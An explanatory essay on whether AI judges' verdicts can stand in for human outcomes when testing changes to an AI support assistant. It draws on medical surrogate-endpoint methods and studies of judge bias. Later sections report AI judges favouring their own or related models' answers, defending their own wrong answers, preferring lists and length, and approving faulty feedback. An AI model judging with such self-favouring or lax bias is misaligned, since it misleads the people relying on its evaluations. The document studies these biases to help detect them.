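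Noise in the model's output can break the surrogacy assumption, as it did for the judge that was right 80% of the time. Persson and colleagues prove that averaging repeated outputs can restore the assumption if the average output captures the treatment's whole effect on the human outcome. The team must then learn μ from averaged outputs too.

#### The test on mean residuals

If people have labelled data from both arms, a team can test the surrogacy assumption. It learns μ from one part of the data and uses it to predict the human outcomes in another part. It then tests whether the average residual (the actual outcome minus the predicted one) in each arm differs from zero.

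If the company learned μ from earlier versions, it would predict a human win rate of 53% for the rewrite with the wrong delivery dates but observe 48%, a mean residual of −5 points. If it learned μ from the old and new versions together, the error would be split between them, with mean residuals of about +2.5 points for the old version and −2.5 for the new one. The company should then also test the difference between the two mean residuals, which is easier to detect than either one alone.

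The test is weaker than the Prentice criterion because it checks only averages, so overestimates and underestimates within an arm can cancel. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, but failing it refutes the assumption if the team has estimated μ well.

Landesberg and Narayan applied the same kind of test to AI judges, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They learned the calibration on one system and checked it on others. The calibration passed for a near-copy of that system, one with a stronger model, and one with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, with a mean residual of −0.31. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the three passes are only weak evidence about human preferences.

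#### The bound for poor overlap

A calibration is unreliable for cases unlike those in the labelled data. Persson and colleagues derive a limit on how far the calibrated effect can shift because the two datasets differ:

largest shift = 2B × (TV₀ + TV₁)

B is the largest absolute value the outcome can take. TV₀ and TV₁ measure how much the distributions of features and outputs differ between the old and new data in each arm, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

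The bound is too loose to help the support company much. Subtracting ½ from every verdict leaves the effects unchanged and reduces B to ½, so the limit is TV₀ + TV₁. A difference of only 2% in each arm would allow a shift of 4 points, more than the human effect of +3. The bound also doesn't account for the risk that a familiar score now means something different, for instance because flattering replies now earn it.

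### The headline experiments

Persson and colleagues tried their method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of 32,487 experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In each experiment, visitors saw one of several headlines for the same article, and Upworthy counted the clicks. The researchers selected 417 experiments in which exactly one of the two most-shown headlines was a question. Question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

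They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to predict each headline's click rate ten times, and averaged the answers. To calibrate the predictions, they tried a linear model as well as random forests and boosted trees, which can fit curved relationships.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question headline (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
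|---|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the effect. Linear calibration still left a statistically significant gap, while the flexible methods did not. The flexible methods' estimates still miss about a third of the effect, although Persson and colleagues say that flexible calibration "closes the gap". Judging by the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the random forest's gap runs from no shortfall to a shortfall of more than 80% of the human effect. The human effect was itself almost five standard errors from zero, so it met Freedman and colleagues' condition for a reasonably precise analysis.

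The residual test gave a similar result. Persson and colleagues learned the calibrations from the earliest 80% of the experiments and tested them on the rest. The mean residual was 3.8 standard errors from zero for the linear model, 1.6 for the random forest and 1.4 for boosted trees. However, they pooled question and non-question headlines, so the test shows whether a method predicted the average click rate, not the difference between the two kinds of headline. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the test as a comparison of effects, which makes the passes by the random forest and boosted trees sound more informative than they are.

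The same split shows how loose the overlap bound is. Later headlines differed so much from earlier ones that the bound allowed a shift of 3.3, although a click rate can't exceed 1. The actual error was at most 0.00013, partly because much of the difference was a change in overall click rates that affected both kinds of headline alike.

### Are new kinds of change the hardest case?

Persson and colleagues conclude that substituting model outputs for people is hardest to justify when a treatment is unlike any tested before, which is also when a substitute would be most useful. Their reasoning is sound because no amount of data on question headlines can show whether a model would miss something about a new page layout.

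The paper's evidence for this conclusion is weak. Its simulation applied a calibration learned from two old treatments to a new one that affected people in a way the model's output didn't capture. The estimate for the new treatment was 0.14 too low, compared with a true effect of 0.72. But the estimate for the old treatments was 0.12 too high, compared with a true effect of 0.30, so the relative error was larger for the old treatments. The paper's main study didn't test a new kind of treatment.

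Landesberg and Narayan's results fit the conclusion better, since their calibration held for ordinary changes of model and prompt but failed for the system least like the original. That system was deliberately unhelpful, though, and few companies would consider adopting one like it.

A judge can also miss part of the effect of a familiar kind of change. Spotify calls the headline archive a near-ideal test case because the treatments are short texts of one type, but the best calibration recovered only about two thirds of the effect. Schultzberg found that offline scores only weakly predicted real effects across 183 interventions from the same archive.

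Whether an AI judge remains valid after a change depends mainly on whether the change affects something that people notice but the judge doesn't detect. A routine rewrite that adds flattery could be riskier than a new feature that lets the assistant reissue lost cards, if the judge can check whether a card is on its way. But the company is less likely to know what its judge misses about a new feature, so it needs stronger evidence before relying on the judge there.

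Unlike a team testing a new page layout, the company can generate the new version's replies to old messages and have customers label a random sample before anyone relies on the assistant. Persson and colleagues recommend a small human pilot of this kind, and a larger one when the treatment is more novel or a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

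## Test whether judged gains predict human gains across many changes

A pilot with human labels covers only one rewrite. To adopt later rewrites without asking customers, the support company needs to know how well judge effects have predicted human effects across many past changes. Medical statisticians turned to the same kind of evidence in the late 1990s.

### From one trial to many

In 1998 Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion explained, which is unstable, with two quantities. The first is the association between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The second is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, which in the support example is 3/6 = 0.5. If every rewrite had this ratio, the company could predict the human effect by halving the judge effect, but a single trial can't show how much the ratio varies between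 treatments.

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes had published a method for comparing the two effects across several trials in 1997. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues followed in 2000 with the version that became standard. Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this approach the gold standard. It treats each trial as a single data point and separates two kinds of association:

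- *Individual-level association* is how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint go together among patients who received the same treatment.
- *Trial-level association* is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint.

The usual measure of trial-level association is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in true-endpoint effects that a straight line through the trials explains. The 41% and 64% that Lassere and colleagues found for blood pressure and stroke are trial-level R² values.

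In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) note that surrogates often have large individual-level associations, while their trial-level associations often fall short of the usual thresholds. Kappa and other measures of judge–human agreement on single replies are individual-level evidence.

R² measures how tightly the points follow the line, but a company deciding on a rewrite also needs to know how large a judge effect must be to predict a human gain. The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, with a stated confidence, some benefit on the true endpoint. For systolic pressure as a surrogate for stroke, it was 7.1 mmHg. The X in the company's written claim is also a surrogate threshold effect.

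### Fixed thresholds and their critics

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) proposed rules for cancer trials in *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011). The rules depend on the correlation R between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true endpoint.

| Correlation R | Status of the surrogate | What an effect on the surrogate can show |
|---|---|---|
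| 0.85 or more | Valid | An effect on the true endpoint |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | Unclear | An effect on the true endpoint, if the surrogate effect exceeds the threshold effect |
| 0.7 or less | Not valid | Nothing about the true endpoint |

Uncertainty about a surrogate counts against it. According to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*, a surrogate reaches the top band only if the lower confidence limit of R exceeds 0.85. In the middle band, IQWiG speaks of proof only if the whole 95% confidence interval of the surrogate effect lies above the threshold effect. If only the 80% interval does, IQWiG calls the result an "indication". These rules require a reliable validation study, and none of the 21 publications on colon and breast cancer that IQWiG reviewed consistently met recognised quality criteria.

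*EU Joint Clinical Assessment* reports that European guidance has adopted a correlation threshold of 0.85, equivalent to an R² of about 0.72, but IQWiG itself concedes that no threshold is generally accepted. A systematic review, *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, counted a surrogate as valid if its R² was at least 0.6. A team presenting a multiple myeloma surrogate to the FDA's advisers in 2024 wanted at least one R² estimate above 0.8. Ge and colleagues call such criteria reasonable but arbitrary.

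A fixed correlation threshold can rule out a surrogate that regulators accept, as blood pressure shows. The R² of 0.41 between effects on systolic pressure and effects on stroke is a correlation of 0.64, which would put systolic pressure in IQWiG's lowest band unless the confidence interval reached above 0.7. IQWiG would then allow no conclusion about stroke, however far a drug lowered the pressure. Yet Lassere and colleagues calculated a usable threshold effect from the same data, and the FDA accepts the surrogate.

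A good surrogate can also fail because there are too few trials. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that cut the rate of both events by 30%, it reached IQWiG's standard of proof through the threshold effect only about 40% of the time. The route through the correlation did worse in every scenario. Both researchers work for a drug company, which would benefit from looser rules, but Ge and colleagues found a similar problem. In their simulations of 10 to 30 trials, a surrogate with a true R² of 0.95 received an average estimate of about 0.70. (The shortfall was larger with more patients per trial, so part of it probably comes from the estimation method.)

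Another weakness of using a minimum R² as the pass mark for a judge is that R² depends on the range of changes in the record. If the company leaves out its small rewrites and keeps the large ones, R² rises even though the judge is no better. The threshold effect is more directly relevant to the company's decision.

### How the Prentice criterion and trial-level surrogacy come apart

Schultzberg's proof that either condition can hold without the other uses two small constructions, restated here for the support assistant.

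Suppose the judge prefers detailed replies. Customers also want detail when they dispute a payment, but they want a short answer when they ask where their card is. Each rewrite adds detail to the replies on one topic and changes nothing else that customers care about, so the Prentice criterion holds for every rewrite. The human effect is then the judge effect multiplied by p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is how often customers prefer a reply when the judge prefers it and p₀ is how often they prefer it when the judge doesn't.

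| Rewrite | Judge effect | p₁ − p₀ | Human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (disputed payments) | +4 | 0.5 | +2 |
| B (card tracking) | +4 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C (disputed payments) | +8 | 0.25 | +2 |
| D (card tracking) | +8 | −0.25 | −2 |

The human effect is as likely to be −2 as +2 whether the judge effect is +4 or +8, so a company that looked only at judge effects would learn nothing about which rewrite to adopt.

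Suppose instead that the judge and the customers each prefer 50% of the old version's replies to the baseline and 56% of the new version's, but within each version, the judge's verdict on a reply is unrelated to the customer's. Among the replies that the judge prefers, customers prefer 50% of the old ones and 56% of the new ones, so the Prentice criterion fails. Yet the judge effect and the human effect are both +6 percentage points. If the two effects matched like this for every rewrite, the judge would always identify the version that customers prefer, even though it couldn't predict which of a version's replies they prefer.

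### Remove the noise from both effects

A record of past changes contains estimates, and sampling noise in either effect makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg gives the size of the distortion:

observed R² = true R² × reliability of judge effects × reliability of human effects

Reliability here is the variance of the true effects across changes, divided by that variance plus the average squared standard error of the estimates. Schultzberg's running example is an invented support assistant whose outcome is the share of problems that stay solved. The true effects on the judge's score have a variance of 4, and their estimates have a standard error of 1 point, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and their estimates have a standard error of 0.3 points, so the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6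 would then be observed as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that didn't correct for reliability might discard a useful judge.

The correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from each variance before calculating R². In the running case the squared covariance of the two effects is 0.216:

uncorrected: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

corrected: 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

The correction works well on average but less well for any one record. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate of R² was 0.37 too low on average, and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates were typically off by about 0.17.

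The correction assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated. This is plausible in Schultzberg's case, where the judge scores a fixed set of tasks and the outcome comes from live users. The assumption fails if the judge scores the same replies that customers read, because a batch of messages that happens to suit the new version makes both effects come out too large. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3, and as 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5.

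Because judge verdicts are inexpensive, the support company can avoid this by calculating the judge effect and the human effect on separate random sets of messages. It can also estimate the covariance of the two errors within each comparison, as Stijven and Gilbert do for clinical trials, and subtract that as well.

### Adopt, test or reject

Schultzberg's decision rule uses the corrected line to predict the human effect of a new change from its judge effect:

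predicted human effect = average human effect + slope × (judge effect − average judge effect)

In the running example, the average judge effect is 0.5 points, the average effect on the outcome is 0.05, and the slope is 0.093. A judge effect of 2.94 points therefore predicts a gain of 0.05 + 0.093 × 2.44 = 0.28 points. The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22, so zero lies 1.28 standard deviations below it. If the variation is normal, the change has a 10% chance of doing no good. If 10% is the most the team will accept, it adopts changes with a judge effect of at least 2.94 points, rejects those at −3.02 or below, and tests the rest on people.

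The slope already allows for noise in the new judge effect. Halving the standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 2.36, and doubling it to 2 raises the threshold to 5.18. The threshold depends even more on R², as these results for the same 10% limit show.

| True R² | Adopt from | Adopted | Rejected | Sent to a human test | Adopted changes that do no good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
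| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Even with a judge whose R² is 0.9, better than most medical surrogates, more than half of the changes in this invented example would still need a human test, partly because many changes in the example are small. The 2.94-point figure also depends on invented inputs, so another team can't reuse it.

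The table assumes that the team knows the true averages, variances and slope, but a real team has to estimate them and sometimes does so badly. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 records of past changes, with a 5% limit on the share of adopted changes that do no good. The share stayed below the limit on average, but 20% of the records with 100 changes produced a rule that exceeded it, as did 6% of those with 400. In the worst case, 17% of adopted changes did no good.

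A hidden minority of unusual changes does more damage. In another simulation with a 10% limit, one change in five came from a group with only a weak link between the two effects. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, yet 26% of the adopted changes did no good.

### The trial on 183 headline changes

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the Upworthy archive. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, and the outcome was the click rate. The estimated effects on both measures were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise could not have hidden a strong relationship. The corrected R² was 0.023. The rule required a rating gain of 134 points to adopt a headline, but the largest possible gain is 100, so every change needed a human test.

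However, the judge rated headlines on clarity rather than appeal. Its instructions asked how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to attract clicks. Holding back the point can win clicks, so the result is weak evidence about whether a judge that tries to predict clicks, or preference, would succeed. When Persson and colleagues asked the same model to predict click rates, it got the direction of question headlines' average effect right, though that is an easier test than predicting 183 separate effects.

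The trial does show that precise scores can still measure the wrong quality, and that the rule fails safely when they do. It also suggests an easy precaution: before collecting a record, a team should check that it has instructed the judge to answer the same question it asks people.

### Why mixed records mislead

Suppose the company's record contains equal numbers of wording edits and model upgrades. Judge effects and human effects both average 0 points for edits and +6 for upgrades. Within each group, both effects have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is 0. Across the whole record, R² is 0.81, but only because upgrades have larger average effects than edits on both measures. The line fitted to the record therefore doesn't help the company choose between two edits.

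Schultzberg also simulated a milder mixture, in which one kind of change had an R² of 0.72 and the other 0.02. Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which is not accurate for either kind. A rule fitted to the mixture adopted 9.8% of the changes of the second kind, and 10.6% of those adopted had no benefit, about twice the 5% limit. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have required a judge effect of 13.5 points, and every change would have gone to a human test.

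Comparisons of whole models, such as AlpacaEval's, are an extreme case of such mixing.

Medical researchers also limit their conclusions to the kinds of treatment they have tested. Stijven and Gilbert, for example, analysed antibody levels as a surrogate for protection in COVID-19 vaccine trials from 2020 and 2021, but did not extend the result to vaccines with other mechanisms or to later variants of the virus.

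Narrow groups also have a drawback, because each contains fewer experiments. Schultzberg's headline experiments fell into ten groups of 9 to 27, and none was large enough to confirm or rule out a relationship. The company may find that it can validate its judge for wording edits, of which it has many, but not for model upgrades, of which it has few.

### What production studies have found

Few companies have published judge effects alongside user outcomes for a series of changes. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues compared ten versions of the card-delivery assistant with the original. After each conversation, customers rated whether they would recommend the service, and versions in which the AI judges found fewer faults got higher recommendation scores. The two versions that reduced faults the most, by 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in recommendation scores. A version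 that the judges rated only slightly better than the original gained almost nothing.

They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. Each point compares a version with the far more limited original, so much of the pattern may come from a few large additions. The plot also leaves out the weak versions that the judges rejected. It suggests that judged gains predict human gains for large improvements, but it gives much less evidence about small edits.

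Microsoft's results for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, are less consistent. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with live experiments for 20 candidate models across two phases of development. In one offline benchmark, an AI judge estimates whether developers would accept or reject each suggestion. Real users tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from candidates with a higher judged ratio of acceptances to rejections, with rank correlations of −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. But the ratio was almost unrelated to how much suggested code users kept in the first phase, and negatively related to it in the second.

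With only 8 to 10 experiments per phase, none of the correlations was statistically significant after adjustment for the number tested. The correlation of −0.45 had a 95% interval from −0.92 to +0.34. Microsoft's engineers treat the results as hypotheses rather than a validated ranking, which seems right. The results also suggest that a team needs to validate separately for each outcome it cares about.

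*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 (R² of about 0.45) between an AI model's overall scores for proposed product strategies and their results in live experiments. The strategies had different objectives and settings, so some of the correlation may come from pooling them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a trial on tens of millions of members of a recommendation service, which found that judge-approved explanations had small benefits over no explanations. Though large, this trial provides only one data point on whether judged gains predict human gains.

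Simple accuracy figures can be misleading. Some vendors offer judges that predict which of two web page designs will win a live experiment. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the new design usually wins in public collections of such experiments, so a judge that always picks it is right 75% to 85% of the time. A team should compare its judge's accuracy with that of always picking the new design.

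Live outcomes can also differ from preferences on a fixed set of messages because people adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) explains that users write different requests to different models, so a comparison on old requests may not rank two models the way a live experiment would. For example, customers who learn that the assistant can reissue cards will start asking it to.

### Build a record of past changes

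The support company can retest earlier versions if it has stored their replies or can still run them, whereas medical researchers can't repeat old trials with a new blood test. It can have today's judge and today's customers compare the earlier versions' replies with the baseline replies. It should include rewrites that it never launched, because if the record contains only changes that the judge preferred, the noise correction can subtract more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this made a true R² of 0.6 look like 1.

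There is no agreed minimum number of changes. Lassere and colleagues had 18 trials, and Buch and Schönstein considered it unrealistic to validate with five or fewer. Schultzberg's simulations suggest that a team needs at least 100 changes of one kind, and preferably several hundred, before it lets a rule adopt changes automatically. With 20 to 50, a team can roughly estimate how judge effects translate into human effects and use the judge effects to decide which changes to test first.

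Measuring human effects for many changes is expensive. With 1,000 customer votes on each version, the standard error of a human effect is about 2.2 points. If true human effects vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured effects have a reliability of about 0.64, which is workable. A hundred such comparisons require 200,000 votes, which cost about $17,000 at 8.3 cents each.

Before looking at any results, the company should group the changes by what the engineers altered: the wording of instructions, the information the assistant can look up, the tools it can use, or the underlying model. It can then plot each change with the judge effect on the horizontal axis, the human effect on the vertical axis, error bars in both directions and a different colour for each group. If the groups form separate clouds, or the lines through them have different slopes, they need separate rules.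 The company should also closely read the replies behind points at the lower right, where the judge effect is positive and the human effect negative, because they may show what the judge misses.

For each group, the company should report the corrected R², the slope and the threshold effect, with intervals from resampling whole changes rather than single messages. It should also fit the line to older changes and check the line's predictions on newer ones. If the line predicts effects that are too high or too low for the newer changes, it isn't ready for use, even with a high R².

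### With only ten changes

Ten changes can't support a rule for adopting rewrites without human labels. Even if the effects were measured without noise, an R² of 0.6 from ten changes would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.89. With 100 changes, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.71. A judge that got the sign right on all ten changes could still get it wrong on as many as 26% of similar changes.

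The plot is still worth making, because one clear failure among ten is enough to show that the judge can pick the wrong winner, and the replies may show why. The company can also use the judge to decide which rewrites to test first, as long as it also sends some low-scoring ones to customers so that the record doesn't consist mostly of rewrites the judge scored highly.

The company can enlarge the record by writing more rewrites for this test, as long as it would seriously consider adopting them. Adding deliberately terrible versions would raise R² in the same way as mixing edits with upgrades, since almost any judge can tell a terrible reply from a good one. Until the record is long enough, the company needs human labels for each rewrite before adopting it, and each labelled rewrite adds a point to the plot.

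## Look for errors that favour one side

Some rewrites may fall at the lower right of the company's plot, where the judge effect is positive and the human effect is negative. If the judge reports only wins and losses and the result isn't due to chance, the judge must have erred at different rates on the two versions.

### Why equal errors shrink an effect and unequal errors can reverse it

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* (Se) is how often the judge prefers a reply to the baseline when customers do. *Specificity* (Sp) is how often it prefers the baseline when customers do. Schultzberg defines them for a judge that marks replies as good or bad, but the algebra is the same for comparisons with a baseline.

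Let h be a version's human win rate. The judge's wins include the replies it rightly prefers and those it wrongly prefers:

judge's win rate = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h)

Write h₀ for the old version's human win rate and h₁ for the new one's. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, subtracting one judge win rate from the other gives

judge effect = (Se + Sp − 1) × (h₁ − h₀)

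With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a human gain of 2 points appears as 1.7 points. The multiplier is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so the measured gain has the right sign.

If the judge's accuracy differs between versions, the same subtraction leaves an extra term:

judge effect = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × (h₁ − h₀) + (Se₁ − Se₀) × h₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − h₁)

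In Schultzberg's example, the true rate rises from 63% to 65%. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both versions, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for the old version and 0.87 for the new one.

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The judge's scores therefore show a loss of 0.25 points for a version that is 2 points better. The lower sensitivity lowers the new version's result by 1.95 points, and that result would otherwise have been a gain of 1.7 points.

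More comparisons make this worse. With 1,000 separate messages for each version, the result is mostly chance, and the judge reports a loss about 55% of the time. With 100,000 messages, it reports a loss 87% of the time, and with a million, it almost always does.

A team that can't measure the accuracy gap may still be able to put an upper limit on it. The extra term is never larger than the larger of the two gaps, in sensitivity and in specificity. If both gaps are at most 3 points, a judge effect of −0.25 points is compatible with any human effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so even the sign of the human effect is unknown. A judge effect of +6 points would be compatible with a human effect from +3.5 to +10.6 points, which is positive throughout, apart from sampling error.

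Gaps this small are hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a 3-point gap in sensitivity, the company would need roughly 2,700 labelled replies from each version. Noisy votes can also make a gap appear where there is none. If a single customer agrees with the majority only 67% of the time, a judge that is equally accurate on both versions in this example would seem about 1.3 points more sensitive on the new version, because a larger share of the votes for that version's replies match the majority's view.

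Unequal accuracy across *changes* is less harmful than unequal accuracy across versions. If the multiplier varies between rewrites with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the variation is unrelated to the effects, a true R² of 0.6 falls only to 0.57 under Schultzberg's formula. But some kinds of change may bring one-sided error, and Schultzberg suggests that replacing the model could do so where editing a prompt would not.

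A judge's errors favour one side when it reacts to some feature differently than customers do and one version has more of that feature. The company can therefore check whether its versions differ in any feature that judges are known to misjudge.

### Replies from the judge's own model or a related one

Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. If humans chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, for example, that model would choose them in 68% when acting as the judge.

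Self-preference matters less for most rewrites than the figure suggests. If both versions of the assistant run on the judge's own model, self-preference raises both win rates against the baseline and largely cancels out. It becomes one-sided when the company moves the assistant from an unrelated model to one related to the judge. Han and Kim found that two Claude judges favoured their own provider's systems in comparisons of this kind.

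Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified from unjustified self-preference using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and the judge chose its own, the largest Qwen model was right 97% of the time in mathematics and the largest Llama model 95%. On the other tasks, the two models were right 81% to 89% of the time.

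However, when the largest Qwen model was the judge and its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but on these two kinds of question they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Models did this less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

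A judge can defend its own wrong answer without favouring itself. One explanation, from the online discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, is that a judge works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is judging, so a model that gets a question wrong will tend to approve the same wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for another model's wrong answer. With that baseline, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

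Either problem hurts the company if the new version shares the judge's mistakes, but the two need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a reply might reduce favouritism, but it can't correct a judge that relies on the same wrong delivery policy as the assistant.

Open-ended replies have no answer key, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

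| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the designated answer of another model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. A company therefore can't assume that a related judge will be too generous. A judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make an upgrade to its own model look worse than it is.

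The baseline in this study corrects for the judge's indecision, but not for its general tastes in style, which Yang and colleagues say it removes. Because the baseline covers every pair in both directions, it should come to about half of the pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict after a swap. A judge that likes lists and writes lists would therefore still appear to favour itself. The measure of "equal quality" is also approximate, because the two scoring models' marks had a correlation of only 0.66, although three human experts' groupings agreed with the classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

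The bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those choices decided the overall winner.

Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated, and that this bias is harder to detect than other known biases. If the company has fine-tuned its assistant on replies written by the judge's model, the assistant counts as related to the judge even if different companies built them. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the task.

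Judges may also favour AI writing over human writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to ones written by people. People wrote the support company's baseline replies, so a judge with this bias would prefer both versions to the baseline nearly every time. Its specificity would be low for both, and its results would show almost none of the real differences between them.

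A simple check is to score both versions with judges from two model families. Suppose judge A, from the same family as the new version's model, puts the new version 4 points ahead, and judge B, from the same family as the old version's model, puts it 3 points behind. The 7-point gap shows that at least one judge is one-sided, but only customers' labels can show which.

### Length and style

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five judge models. Style preference, mostly for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no preference. Sensitivity to answer order, which researchers have studied far more, was at most 0.04.

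The direction of length bias varied between judges. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones (−0.12). A correction designed for a judge that favours long answers could therefore make another judge worse.

EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers were presented and counted how often GPT-4o reversed its choice. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed the choice in 39.4% of cases, and the average across five features of presentation was 28.6%. In separate tests, changing an answer's length reversed the choice 36.6% of the time.

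Not all of these reversals are errors, since customers may like lists too and a longer answer may explain more. Some verdicts would also have flipped if the judge had read the same pair again. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates are a reason to test a current judge but don't estimate its bias.

The company can test for this with only a few hundred of the old version's replies. It changes only their layout, then has both the judge and customers compare the original and reformatted replies with the baseline. Suppose lists raise the win rate by 8 points with the judge and 2 points with customers. In past rewrites, a 6-point gain with the judge corresponded to a gain of about 3 points with customers, so the company would have predicted a 4-point gain with customers, which is 2 points too high. If a rewrite turns half of the replies into lists, the company should expect its prediction to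 be about 1 point too high.

Removing the judge's preference for lists altogether would be a mistake here, because customers share part of it. Correcting a judge until length has no influence on it would also be a mistake, because that assumes customers don't care about length.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges lists much the same possible sources of bias: longer answers, the order of the options, grammar and formatting, and answers from related models. The guidance also warns that judges can miss incorrect or unsafe outputs, which is a different sort of problem.

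### Work beyond the judge's competence

A judge can miss a fault because it lacks the knowledge or information to recognise it. This doesn't favour either version in a comparison if both have the fault equally often. It favours the new version when a change introduces faults that the judge catches less often than the old ones.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 might catch 95% of the old version's losing replies, most of which are rude or incomplete. With the new version, the human win rate falls from 50% to 48%. A tenth of the new version's losing replies lose because they give a wrong delivery date, and the judge catches only 30% of those. This lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.885. By the formula, the judged win rate then rises by 1.7 points, even though the human win rate fell by 2.

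Many judges may be poor at catching faults. A centre at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then check that feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that most of them approved nearly everything, valid or not. Their overall accuracy still looked good because most of the feedback was valid. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* adds that a model's general preference rating didn't predict how well it caught invalid feedback. A company should report specificity (the share of invalid items a judge rejects) separately from overall agreement.

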